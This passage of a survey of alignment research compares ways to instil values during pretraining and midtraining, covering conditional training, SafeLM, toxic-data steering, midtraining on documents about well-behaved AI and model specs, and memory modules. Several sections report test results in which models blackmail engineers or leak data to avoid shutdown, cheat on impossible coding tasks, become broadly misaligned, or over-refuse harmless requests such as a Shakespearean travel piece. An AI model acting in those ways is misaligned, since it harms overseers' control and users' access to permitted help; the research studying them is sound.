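Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behavior the account covers. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model likes and one it dislikes. The model continued the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, its base model produced the two results about equally often. So post-training had affected text outside the assistant's replies. The researchers expect much larger post-training runs could create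 goals that belong to no character from pretraining. According to Minder and colleagues, some laboratories already use about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

### Pretraining with feedback

In "Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences", Korbak and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of ways to use preferences during pretraining. Their models had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal data such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the language's official style guide. Despite the paper's title, software rather than people judged the text. An existing classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and other programs counted personal details and style errors.

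Write $x$ for a document with segments $x^1,\dots,x^n$, which are sentences or lines of code. $R(x^i)$ is the score of a segment, with higher values for better text, and $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the document. Ordinary pretraining maximizes $\log \pi_\theta(x)$. Filtering does the same but ignores any document whose average score is too low:

$$J_{\text{filter}}(x)=\begin{cases}\log \pi_\theta(x) & \text{if } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R(x^i)>t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

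Conditional training keeps every document and puts a marker $c^i$ before each segment. The marker is "good" if the segment's score reaches the threshold $t$ and "bad" if it doesn't:

$$J_{\text{cond}}(x)=\log \pi_\theta(c^1,x^1,c^2,x^2,\dots,c^n,x^n).$$

Unlikelihood training raises the probability of good segments and lowers the probability of each token in bad ones:

$$J_{\text{unlike}}(x)=\sum_{R(x^i)>t}\log \pi_\theta(x^i\mid x^{<i})+\alpha\sum_{R(x^i)\le t}\;\sum_j\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(x^i_j\mid x^{<i},x^i_{<j})\big).$$

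Here $x^{<i}$ is the earlier segments, $x^i_j$ is the $j$-th token of segment $i$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. The last two objectives come from reinforcement learning. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's log-probability by $\exp(R(x^i)/\beta)$, so higher-scoring text counts for more, and $\beta$ controls how much more. Advantage-weighted regression first subtracts the model's predicted score from $R(x^i)$.

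Suppose a document consists of the sentences "The train left at nine" and "The guard was an idiot", and the classifier gives them toxicity probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.9. Korbak and colleagues set the cut-off for conditional training at 0.00056, so the first sentence gets a good marker and the second a bad one. Write $g$ and $b$ for the markers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the sentences. The objective splits into four parts:

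$$\log\pi_\theta(g)+\log\pi_\theta(s_1\mid g)+\log\pi_\theta(b\mid g,s_1)+\log\pi_\theta(s_2\mid g,s_1,b).$$

The model still learns to predict the insult, but only after a bad marker. During generation, the software starts with a good marker and sets the probability of producing either marker to zero. Filtering would drop the whole document, including its harmless first sentence, because the average toxicity is about 0.45. Unlikelihood training would keep the first sentence but lower the probability of every token in the second, even "the" and "was".

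Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 passages from each model without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about a thirteenth as high. The same classifier scored these passages and labelled the training text, so the result partly reflects how well the model learned that classifier's scoring, including its mistakes.

Conditional training reduced ability only slightly. The model matched ordinary pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage and came closer to it than the other methods did on a set of language-understanding tasks. It fell behind on writing working code, where filtering did better. Filtering was also strong on safety, but on two of the three tasks its outputs moved furthest from those of GPT-3, which the researchers used as a stand-in for general ability. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity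 well but made the same model much worse at word prediction. The two methods from reinforcement learning improved the scores only slightly.

The researchers then had another language model write prompts designed to cause bad output. In each of ten rounds, it imitated the prompts that had worked best so far. The worst prompt for the ordinary model produced an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditionally trained one. Conditional training also greatly reduced the average leakage of personal data, but its single worst prompt, a list of email addresses, caused more leakage than any prompt the attacker found for the ordinary model. Scores under attack were still rising after ten rounds for every method.

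### Timing or quantity

To compare early and late feedback, Korbak and colleagues took checkpoints from ordinary pretraining at 50% and 90% of the data and trained them on the remaining data with feedback. The table shows the scores for personal data, where lower is better.

| Start of feedback | Tokens without feedback | Tokens with feedback | Personal-data score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the beginning | 0 | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
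| Halfway | 1.66 billion | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| After 90% | 2.97 billion | about 0.3 billion | 0.0023 |

Korbak and colleagues say in their results that the last run used 3.3 billion tokens, but their description of the setup gives about 300 million. The smaller number must be right, because the whole training set had only 3.32 billion tokens.

All three models were trained on the same total amount of text, and the one with the earliest feedback did best. But it also received twice as much feedback as the second model and about eleven times as much as the third, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. It would have been useful to compare the model that received feedback only during the second half of training with a fourth that received it only during the first half. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment is "closely tied to the quantity of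 human feedback".

The late models were also at a disadvantage because they had to learn the two markers as new tokens. This visibly worsened their output for the first 100 million tokens, a third of the shortest run. Korbak and colleagues call early feedback two to three times more effective on personal data, but the scores in the table differ by factors of only 1.4 and 1.8.

Pretraining has room for much more feedback than post-training does, which may still be a good practical reason to start early. Even the shortest run used 10% of its tokens for feedback, far more than developers typically used for fine-tuning at the time. Labelling the text takes little compute, because the classifier can be much smaller than the model. Korbak and colleagues also point to Google's PaLM 2, which got good results on toxicity with markers on only a fraction of its pretraining text.

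Korbak's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, includes the same experiments and treats alignment as Bayesian inference. The pretrained model is a prior, a starting distribution over possible texts, and training on preferences updates it with evidence about what people want. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result regardless of when the evidence arrives. If the same amount of feedback works better early, the reason must be that gradient descent only approximates exact updating, for example because behaviors learned early are hard to undo. The thesis concludes, slightly more cautiously than the original paper, that early feedback "tends to be more effective" than feedback in fine-tuning alone.

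### Pretraining the judge

Preference model pretraining has a similar name but trains a different network, the preference model rather than the assistant. A preference model predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use its scores as rewards when they train the assistant with reinforcement learning. Human comparisons are expensive, so Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, looked for cheaper data to train the preference model on before the human comparisons.

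"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" describes an extra training stage between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning on smaller target datasets. In this stage, the language model trained on millions of comparisons from public websites, including more and less popular answers on Stack Exchange, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia passages before and after editors removed vandalism. The extra stage helped models with more than about a billion weights, especially when there were only 500 comparisons to fine-tune on.

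Askell and colleagues also used good and bad labels. If people preferred answer A to answer B, the judge learned to rank A labelled "good" above A labelled "bad", and B labelled "bad" above B labelled "good". After fine-tuning on 500 comparisons, judges trained this way were about five percentage points more accurate than those trained on the original rankings. The researchers think that learning a detailed ranking from one website makes it harder for the judge to learn another. The assistant learns from the judge only in post-training, so better judges would also help developers who add values late.

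### SafeLM

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied several pretraining methods together to a larger model. Their model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion weights. Two classifiers rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and the researchers kept the higher rating. They then treated the text according to its rating:

- Text rated 1 to 3 went to another language model, which rewrote it with an explanation of the risks or the context. A web page offering a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
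- Text rated 4 or 5 became conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and gives a reason.
- The researchers also turned those refusals into articles and lessons about ethics, which they call moral education.
- Unsafe passages got a special token, a harm tag, at random places amounting to 5% of their length. Safe text never contained it.

SafeLM uses the probability of its harm tag as a warning while the model writes, whereas conditional training starts the output from a good marker. An ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers, extends each with likely next tokens and retains the most probable results. After extending the answers, Safe Beam Search calculates how likely the harm tag is to come next in each one and discards the half where the tag is most likely. It then keeps the most probable of the remaining answers.

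This makes generation slower, because the model has to look one token ahead for every candidate. The rule is also relative, so it keeps half of the candidates and discards the other half even if all of them are dangerous or all are harmless.

Before any post-training, a model pretrained on ordinary text completed 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained model. Both then learned to follow instructions from a dataset that included refusals, and attack success fell to almost zero for both. The difference returned when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety. They repeated this procedure while adding their methods one at a time:

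| Pretraining text | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten unsafe text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Harm tags added | about 8% |

Removing all the unsafe text made the model less safe than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues think a model needs to see harmful material to learn how to respond to it. The other rows show that the content of pretraining text matters, but they have the same problem as the experiment by Korbak and colleagues. Each step gave the model more text about harm and how to deal with it, and no model received the same rewritten text, refusals and lessons late in training.

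Maini and colleagues tested the timing of the harm tags. Tags reduced attack success more when introduced in pretraining than when introduced only in instruction tuning, but the advantage is much smaller than the respective attack success rates of about 8% and 30% suggest. The model with the 30% rate had ordinary pretraining, so it also lacked the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral education. Its rate is better compared with the 38.8% in the first row, which makes the reduction about 9 points. Tags in pretraining reduced attack success by about 12 points, from 20.0%, which is also a larger share of the starting rate.

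### How much SafeLM refuses

A model can also resist attacks by refusing too much. Maini and colleagues tested for this with 300 harmless requests on sensitive topics and found that safety pretraining did not increase refusals, although their introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness. Later tests were less favorable. In two examples from *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), SafeLM refused to write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare, calling it inappropriate, and refused to write a diaper advertisement because the product was for children.

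Minder and colleagues measured the problem while testing their own pretraining method. SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, while their models refused between 13.6% and 17.2%. SafeLM resisted more attacks, but it had also trained on ten times as many tokens.

They then replaced the original post-training on SafeLM's base model with their own. Refusals of harmless prompts fell to 17.3%, within a fraction of a point of the rate for their own models, but attacks succeeded more often. Most of the excess refusal therefore came from post-training, which counts in favor of safety pretraining. But some of SafeLM's resistance to attacks also came from post-training.

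Tests on base models avoid this difficulty because these models have had no post-training. *Beyond Safe Data* reports such a test for a method that adds regular safety reflections to pretraining. On the harmful prompts that Maini and colleagues released for base models, attack success fell from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% with a second version of the method. The ordinary model's 9.89% is far below the 44% that Maini and colleagues measured for their own ordinary model, so only comparisons within each study are very informative.

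### Why some toxic text helps

Conditional training and SafeLM both keep harmful text but change how the model learns from it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether plain toxic text, without labels or rewriting, could also be useful. A model that has rarely seen a concept may represent it in nearly the same way as something unrelated. If $v_i$ is the direction in the activations that stands for feature $i$, scaled to length one, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

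$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|.$$

When two features overlap, or are entangled, pushing the activations away from one also disturbs the other. Li and colleagues trained tiny models that had to fit twelve features into four dimensions, with one group of features rare in the training data. As they made that group more common, its entanglement fell towards the level of the other features. They expected toxicity to behave the same way in a real language model.

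The researchers trained models of about one billion weights on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. These posts made up as much as 25% of the data, and the total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts the activations of 30 attention heads along a direction found by probes. The table compares toxicity scores out of 100 on one of their two tests.

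| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment and less toxic after every treatment. With weak steering, the two models predicted ordinary text almost equally well, with losses of 2.65 and 2.63. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more, raising its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. It is fairer to compare the strongly steered clean model with the 4chan model under medium steering, which had a similar loss of 2.85. The 4chan model's toxicity was then 8.19, still less than half that of the clean model.

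Li and colleagues also tried two methods that, much like conditional training, write toxicity ratings into the pretraining text. Toxicity fell to 22.02 and 18.99, with losses of 2.71 and 2.73. The 4chan model with weak steering had both lower toxicity and lower loss. In this comparison, a component attached after training worked better than preferences in pretraining, but it needed a model that pretraining had prepared well for steering.

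The probe results give some support to the proposed explanation. On average, probes detected toxicity only about one percentage point more accurately in a model trained on 25% 4chan posts than in the clean model. But more of the 4chan model's attention heads reached high accuracy, and steering uses only the most accurate heads. Protection against deliberate attacks improved less. With strong steering, attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one. Without steering, they succeeded at least 80% of the time on both.

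Steering worked best when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the pretraining data, and larger shares made the steered models more toxic again. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by experiment, since a larger model might need a different one. The result may not apply to other kinds of harmful text. A model has to recognize insults to avoid them, but it can't reveal instructions for making a weapon if it never learned them.

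## The case for intervening late in pretraining

A developer that puts preferences into pretraining has to repeat the whole run if it later wants different values or finds that the documents were badly written. It takes less compute to train an existing base model briefly on documents about how an AI system should behave, and then carry on with post-training as usual. Researchers call this alignment midtraining.

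Supporters of intervening late in pretraining expect the documents added at that stage to change what the model learns afterwards. Post-training mostly shows the model examples of good answers, and any set of examples fits several explanations. An assistant that won't help with a burglary might care about the victim, or it might only be avoiding certain words. A model that has already read why the assistant refuses may be more likely to learn the intended explanation from the same examples.

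### Documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether the stories and articles about hostile AI systems in ordinary web text make a model behave worse. They trained several versions of their 6.9-billion-weight model, varying only the text about AI.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. Other language models then wrote documents about AI systems in situations like those in the article questions. Each article question had about 2,800 documents in which the AI chose the aligned action and explained why it rejected the alternative. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so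 they test whether the effect carries over to new scenarios.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, in percent. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text.

| Text about AI | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions after post-training | Textbook questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
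| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues think this is because the filtered training data contained nothing about such situations, so the model learned little about what an AI system should do in them.

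The documents about badly behaved AI made the base model slightly worse on the article questions, but after post-training that model did better than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues compare this with *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, where early exposure to toxic text made toxicity easier to remove later.

Post-training made the best model slightly worse, probably because the safety examples used in post-training dealt with toxic content and dangerous requests rather than deception or power-seeking. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 9% with the good documents and 34% without them.

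A capable model can easily tell which action is misaligned. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time under the same kind of prompt, and 99% of the time when the prompt asked what a misaligned AI would do. OLMo 3 7B, a public model similar in size to Tice and colleagues' model but more capable, scored 15% with no special prompt, close to the 13% that theirs reached with their documents. A better-trained model might therefore gain less from the documents than theirs did.

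The close match between documents and questions probably helped too. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a kind AI companion. These stories reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents about specific high-stakes decisions.

Average accuracy on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout training, and to 47% when they appeared only near the end. Tice and colleagues call these drops minimal, but they were uneven across tests. The model trained with the documents throughout lost 11 points on a school science test and 11 on a test of physical common sense. The models given the documents only near the end lost six points on MMLU. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

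### How late the documents can come

The main evidence for intervening late is a comparison of three training schedules. One model trained on the documents throughout pretraining and midtraining. Another trained on them only in midtraining, where they again made up about 1% of the text. A third finished midtraining without them and then trained on one billion extra tokens, half of them from the documents. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices on the article questions.

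| When the model read the documents | Tokens of documents | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Midtraining only | about 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Extra training at the end | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

Late documents had the largest effect on the base model, but more of that effect faded in post-training. The gap between 13.2% and 15.2% is about as large as the uncertainty from prompt wording alone. In parallel models trained on filtered web text, the order reversed, with 15.6% for documents throughout and 11.9% for documents at the end.

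Tice and colleagues' claim that midtraining captures most of the benefit holds only for some prompts. Midtraining captured about 80% of the benefit with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, but only about half without a special prompt. The extra training at the end captured about 90% or more in both cases.

The model given documents throughout was trained on about eleven times as many document tokens as either of the others, so quantity could explain its small lead, as in the experiment by Korbak and colleagues. The two late schedules used similar amounts but differed in both timing and concentration, with documents making up half the text in one and a hundredth in the other. The comparison shows that a small late dose can nearly match a large one spread over the whole run, but not what the same small dose would have done early on.

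The result is still useful for a developer with limited money. The extra training used less than 0.2% of all the tokens, or roughly 40 chip-hours if compute rises in proportion to tokens. Generating a billion tokens of synthetic text cost about $500. A research group can therefore try many versions of the documents on the same base model.

Documents added at the end of pretraining can also do harm. When they described badly behaved AI, the base model chose the misaligned action 73.5% of the time. Post-training reduced this only to 45.7%, still well above the 34.9% for the model trained without added documents, so developers would need to check late pretraining text with particular care.

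### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow training, such as training on insecure code. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned each of their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme sports advice. All four became broadly misaligned, and no kind of pretraining text gave consistent protection. A model trained on the good documents throughout recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

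In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues, a later team that included Tice, designed documents specifically for this problem. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-weight model, then trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents describing a quarantine mode marked by this token. In the documents, AI systems are allowed to misbehave for research purposes in quarantine mode and behave well outside it. The team then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the prompt, and tested it without the token.

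Broad misalignment averaged 17%, compared with 41% for a model that was fine-tuned with the same prompts but hadn't read the documents. The method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Prompts that resembled the quarantine prompts also brought back some of the bad behavior, even without the token.

Inoculation prompting, a simpler method, gave about the same protection against broad misalignment and reduced risky advice further, without any midtraining. In this method, the fine-tuning prompts include an explicit instruction to give harmful advice, much like the requests for insecure code that Marks and colleagues discuss.

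### Midtraining on a model spec

Tice and colleagues wrote about AI systems in general. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used documents about the developer's own instructions instead. A model spec sets out how a company wants its model to behave. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, calls its own a constitution. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model writes a varied collection of documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.
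2. The model being trained learns to predict this text, just as in pretraining.
3. The developer fine-tunes it on conversations that follow the spec.

The simplest experiment fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Before that, one copy was trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a belief in affordable goods, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second gave more pro-American political opinions. The fine-tuning data was identical, so the documents must have caused the difference.

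This doesn't yet prove that the documents changed how the model learned from the cheese examples. Reading a lot of pro-American text could make a model more pro-American without any help from cheese. Li and colleagues found that the documents alone had less effect than documents and fine-tuning together. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models and calculated the interaction directly:

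$$I = T_{\text{docs, cheese}} - T_{\text{cheese only}} - T_{\text{docs only}} + T_{\text{neither}}.$$

Here $T$ is how strongly the model shows the value in question. If the effects of the documents and the fine-tuning simply add up, $I$ is zero. A positive value means that the documents have more effect when the cheese examples follow them. Of twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The largest was 0.20. The effect seems real in some models, but it is much less dependable than the original example suggests.

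Li and colleagues also tested more serious behavior. In the test, a model acting as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by, for example, leaking company data. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without tools, quite unlike the agent task. The table gives the rate of harmful actions, in percent.

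| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor alignment fine-tuning | 68 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5 | 7 |

The documents took 41 million tokens and reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed for similar results by a factor of 10 to 60. With enough examples that included reasoning, however, Qwen3-32B came close to zero with or without the documents, so midtraining did not make that model safer than fine-tuning alone could.

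The content of the spec also mattered. Starting from five bare rules, Li and colleagues added either explanations of the values behind them or an equal length of more detailed rules. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but explanations did more to stop the model from twisting its safety rules to justify harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with detailed rules.

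Baines and colleagues retrained the Qwen2.5 model and got a similar result, with 6% harmful actions. They then replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples with answers that violated the spec. Harmful actions rose to 31% with the documents and 65% without them. When 20% of the examples were bad, the rate with the documents was 67%, about where it had started. The documents helped protect against a few bad examples, but a developer would still have to keep the fine-tuning data very clean.

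The replication also shows that "midtraining" describes this experiment only loosely. The released component that carries the documents' effect is a LoRA adapter, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been through ordinary post-training. The agentic result therefore supports teaching the reasons before the examples, but it is weaker evidence that this teaching has to come before post-training or change the backbone's own weights.

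### Anthropic's constitution and stories

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic applied similar methods to its own models. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, so in unfamiliar agent tasks the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave. This explanation is close to the persona selection model. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when a test scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

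The researchers trained on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems acting well, and then on ordinary chats. With a large collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many dealt with ordinary difficult conversations.

Tice and colleagues had found little benefit from fiction, and suspected that their small models couldn't apply lessons from everyday stories to high-stakes decisions. Anthropic's stories also spelled out the character's reasoning and emotions, which may have made the lessons easier to learn. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter.

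They also turned the same material into questions and answers and found that documents taught the content of the constitution better. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, report a similar advantage for an 8-billion-parameter model. On a 26-question test of compassion for animals, the model scored 77% after training on documents and 40% after training on questions and answers. But the documents supplied 5.1 million tokens of relevant text and the answers only 0.19 million, so format may not explain the difference. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

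Anthropic's results lasted better, though under more favorable conditions. Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior. The versions already trained on the constitution documents started ahead and stayed ahead. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Those models behave much better in such tests, but Anthropic improved other parts of their training at the same time, so it's unclear from their results how much the documents contributed.

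Good post-training data can also have a large effect without any documents. Claude Sonnet 4 took a harmful action in 22% of cases on average across three tests. Training on just 3 million tokens of chats in which users asked for advice about their ethical dilemmas reduced this to about 1%. The reduction depended heavily on the quality of the answers, as the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

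### A test with reasoning training

The main evidence against adding documents late in pretraining comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One version trained on 340 million tokens of the documents about well-behaved AI from Tice and colleagues, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

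The three versions ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues. All three scored much higher than in the original study, and the differences between them were smaller. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions, which are less closely related to the documents.

The results of seven chat tests were confusing. Both kinds of document left the model at least as well behaved as no documents, and on most tests it made no difference whether the AI in them had behaved well or badly. Documents showing good behavior led to better results on a blackmail scenario, while those showing bad behavior led to better results on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being.

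The agentic tests measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on programming tasks that were impossible to pass honestly. The three versions did not differ significantly on average across these tests. Additional reinforcement learning changed behavior more than either set of documents did.

The version trained on bad documents makes this result hard to dismiss. If the documents teach a model how AI systems behave, good and bad examples should push it in opposite directions. The examples did so on questions like those in the documents, but on almost no others. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may simply have made the topic of alignment more prominent, which could help the model learn good behavior later. Both sets may also have made the model better at noticing that it was being tested, but the researchers did not check this.

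### Why the effect may have disappeared

OpenAI lists several variations that might work better, including a different kind of document, such as text about the model's own spec. Li et al. and Kutasov et al. both used such documents and found large effects on agentic tests. But they also used different models and post-training, so their findings can't show that better documents would have changed OpenAI's results.

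Baines and colleagues provide a partial test. They invented a shipping company whose AI dispatcher assigns crews either by a charter of fairness rules or by lowest price. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price favored the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. With documents about profit instead and the same fine-tuning, it chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

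Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% when just 164 of the examples were replaced with ones that favored price over the charter. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a control after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. So text about explicit principles can also lose its influence during reinforcement learning.

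A shortage of documents is a less convincing explanation. OpenAI used about eight times as many tokens as Li and colleagues, and Anthropic saw an effect from 14 million tokens of stories. Baines and colleagues used up to a billion tokens of midtraining and still found that the mix of fine-tuning examples mattered more than the number of documents. A longer course of reinforcement learning might require more documents, but OpenAI tried only one amount.

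OpenAI also tried inserting the documents at only one point, after pretraining. Their effects might last longer if they were included from the beginning, but the study of training stages by Tice and colleagues can't settle this because its post-training included no reinforcement learning.

The lack of safety training seems the most plausible explanation. Li and colleagues found that documents alone had a much smaller effect than documents followed by alignment fine-tuning, and Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit persisted when reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior. OpenAI's models had no such training for the documents to influence. Researchers could test this explanation directly by giving all three versions the same safety training and rerunning the agentic tests.

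Even with suitable fine-tuning, documents do not reliably teach behavior that the fine-tuning examples leave out. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on five of the charter's seven rules and tested them on the other two, which had appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on the charter's text. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone apply them.

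## The case for separate components trained together with the model

When developers teach a model by adding documents during training, they get no separate component to correct or remove later. Some researchers want to avoid this by giving chosen facts or concepts their own part of the network while the backbone is still learning. A developer could then inspect, edit or remove that part.

A finished model has already memorized facts throughout its weights. If a developer then attaches a database, many facts will be stored in both places, and deleting one from the database leaves the copy in the weights. A model that could look up a fact from the start of training may never need to memorize it. Joint training could therefore give developers more control over what a model knows, even if it doesn't improve performance.

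### How a model uses a memory

Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, gave a model called RETRO a database of ordinary text. It works in five steps:

1. The software splits the input into chunks of 64 tokens.
2. BERT, an older language model with frozen weights, turns each chunk into a vector that summarizes its content.
3. The software finds the database passages with the closest vectors. It fetches each one along with the text that followed it in the original document.
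4. A small encoder network turns the fetched text into activations.
5. As the model predicts the next chunk, extra layers add information from those activations to its own.

The extra layers use cross-attention. Let $h$ be the model's activation at one position and $Y$ a matrix with one row for each fetched token. The layer adds the following to $h$:

$$\operatorname{CA}(h,Y)=\operatorname{softmax}(YKQ^\top h)\,YV.$$

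$K$, $Q$ and $V$ are trained matrices. The product $YKQ^\top h$ gives each fetched token a relevance score. The result is an average of the fetched information, weighted by the softmax of those scores.

Engram, DeepSeek's memory module, stores learned vectors instead of text and finds them by exact wording. In the 27-billion-weight test model, eight hash functions turn the last two tokens into eight addresses, and eight more do the same for the last three. The module joins the vectors at those addresses into one long vector $e$ and computes a gate:

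$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{norm}(h)\cdot\operatorname{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,W_V e.$$

Here $W_K$ and $W_V$ are trained matrices, $d$ is the length of $h$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The gate opens at the end of familiar phrases such as "Alexander the Great". Unrelated phrases sometimes share an address, and using several addresses reduces the resulting errors. The original design also has a small smoothing step, which *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) drops. The released model's two Engram modules hold 196 billion weights.

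### Attached and joint memory compared

Borgeaud and colleagues trained RETRO from scratch and also retrofitted finished models. For the retrofit, they froze the original weights and trained only the cross-attention layers and the encoder, which made up less than 10% of the weights in the 7-billion-weight model. This took 6 million sequences, 3% of the number used in pretraining. The retrofitted models quickly overtook the originals and almost matched the versions trained from scratch. The paper plots the remaining gap but doesn't give a number for it.

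Retrofitting also has the practical advantage that, with retrieval off, the model behaves exactly as it did before retrofitting. It was the only sensible choice for a small Wikipedia dataset, because a RETRO model trained from scratch would have overfitted.

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) made a more direct comparison. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 broad topics, split each topic into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this to get four levels. Each topic can have its own block of weights. Given a question, the software finds the closest topic at each level and adds the matching blocks to the backbone model's feed-forward layers. A backbone of 160 million weights used 18 million memory weights at a time from a bank of 4.6 billion.

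| Training | Specific knowledge, % | Common knowledge, % | Wikipedia perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
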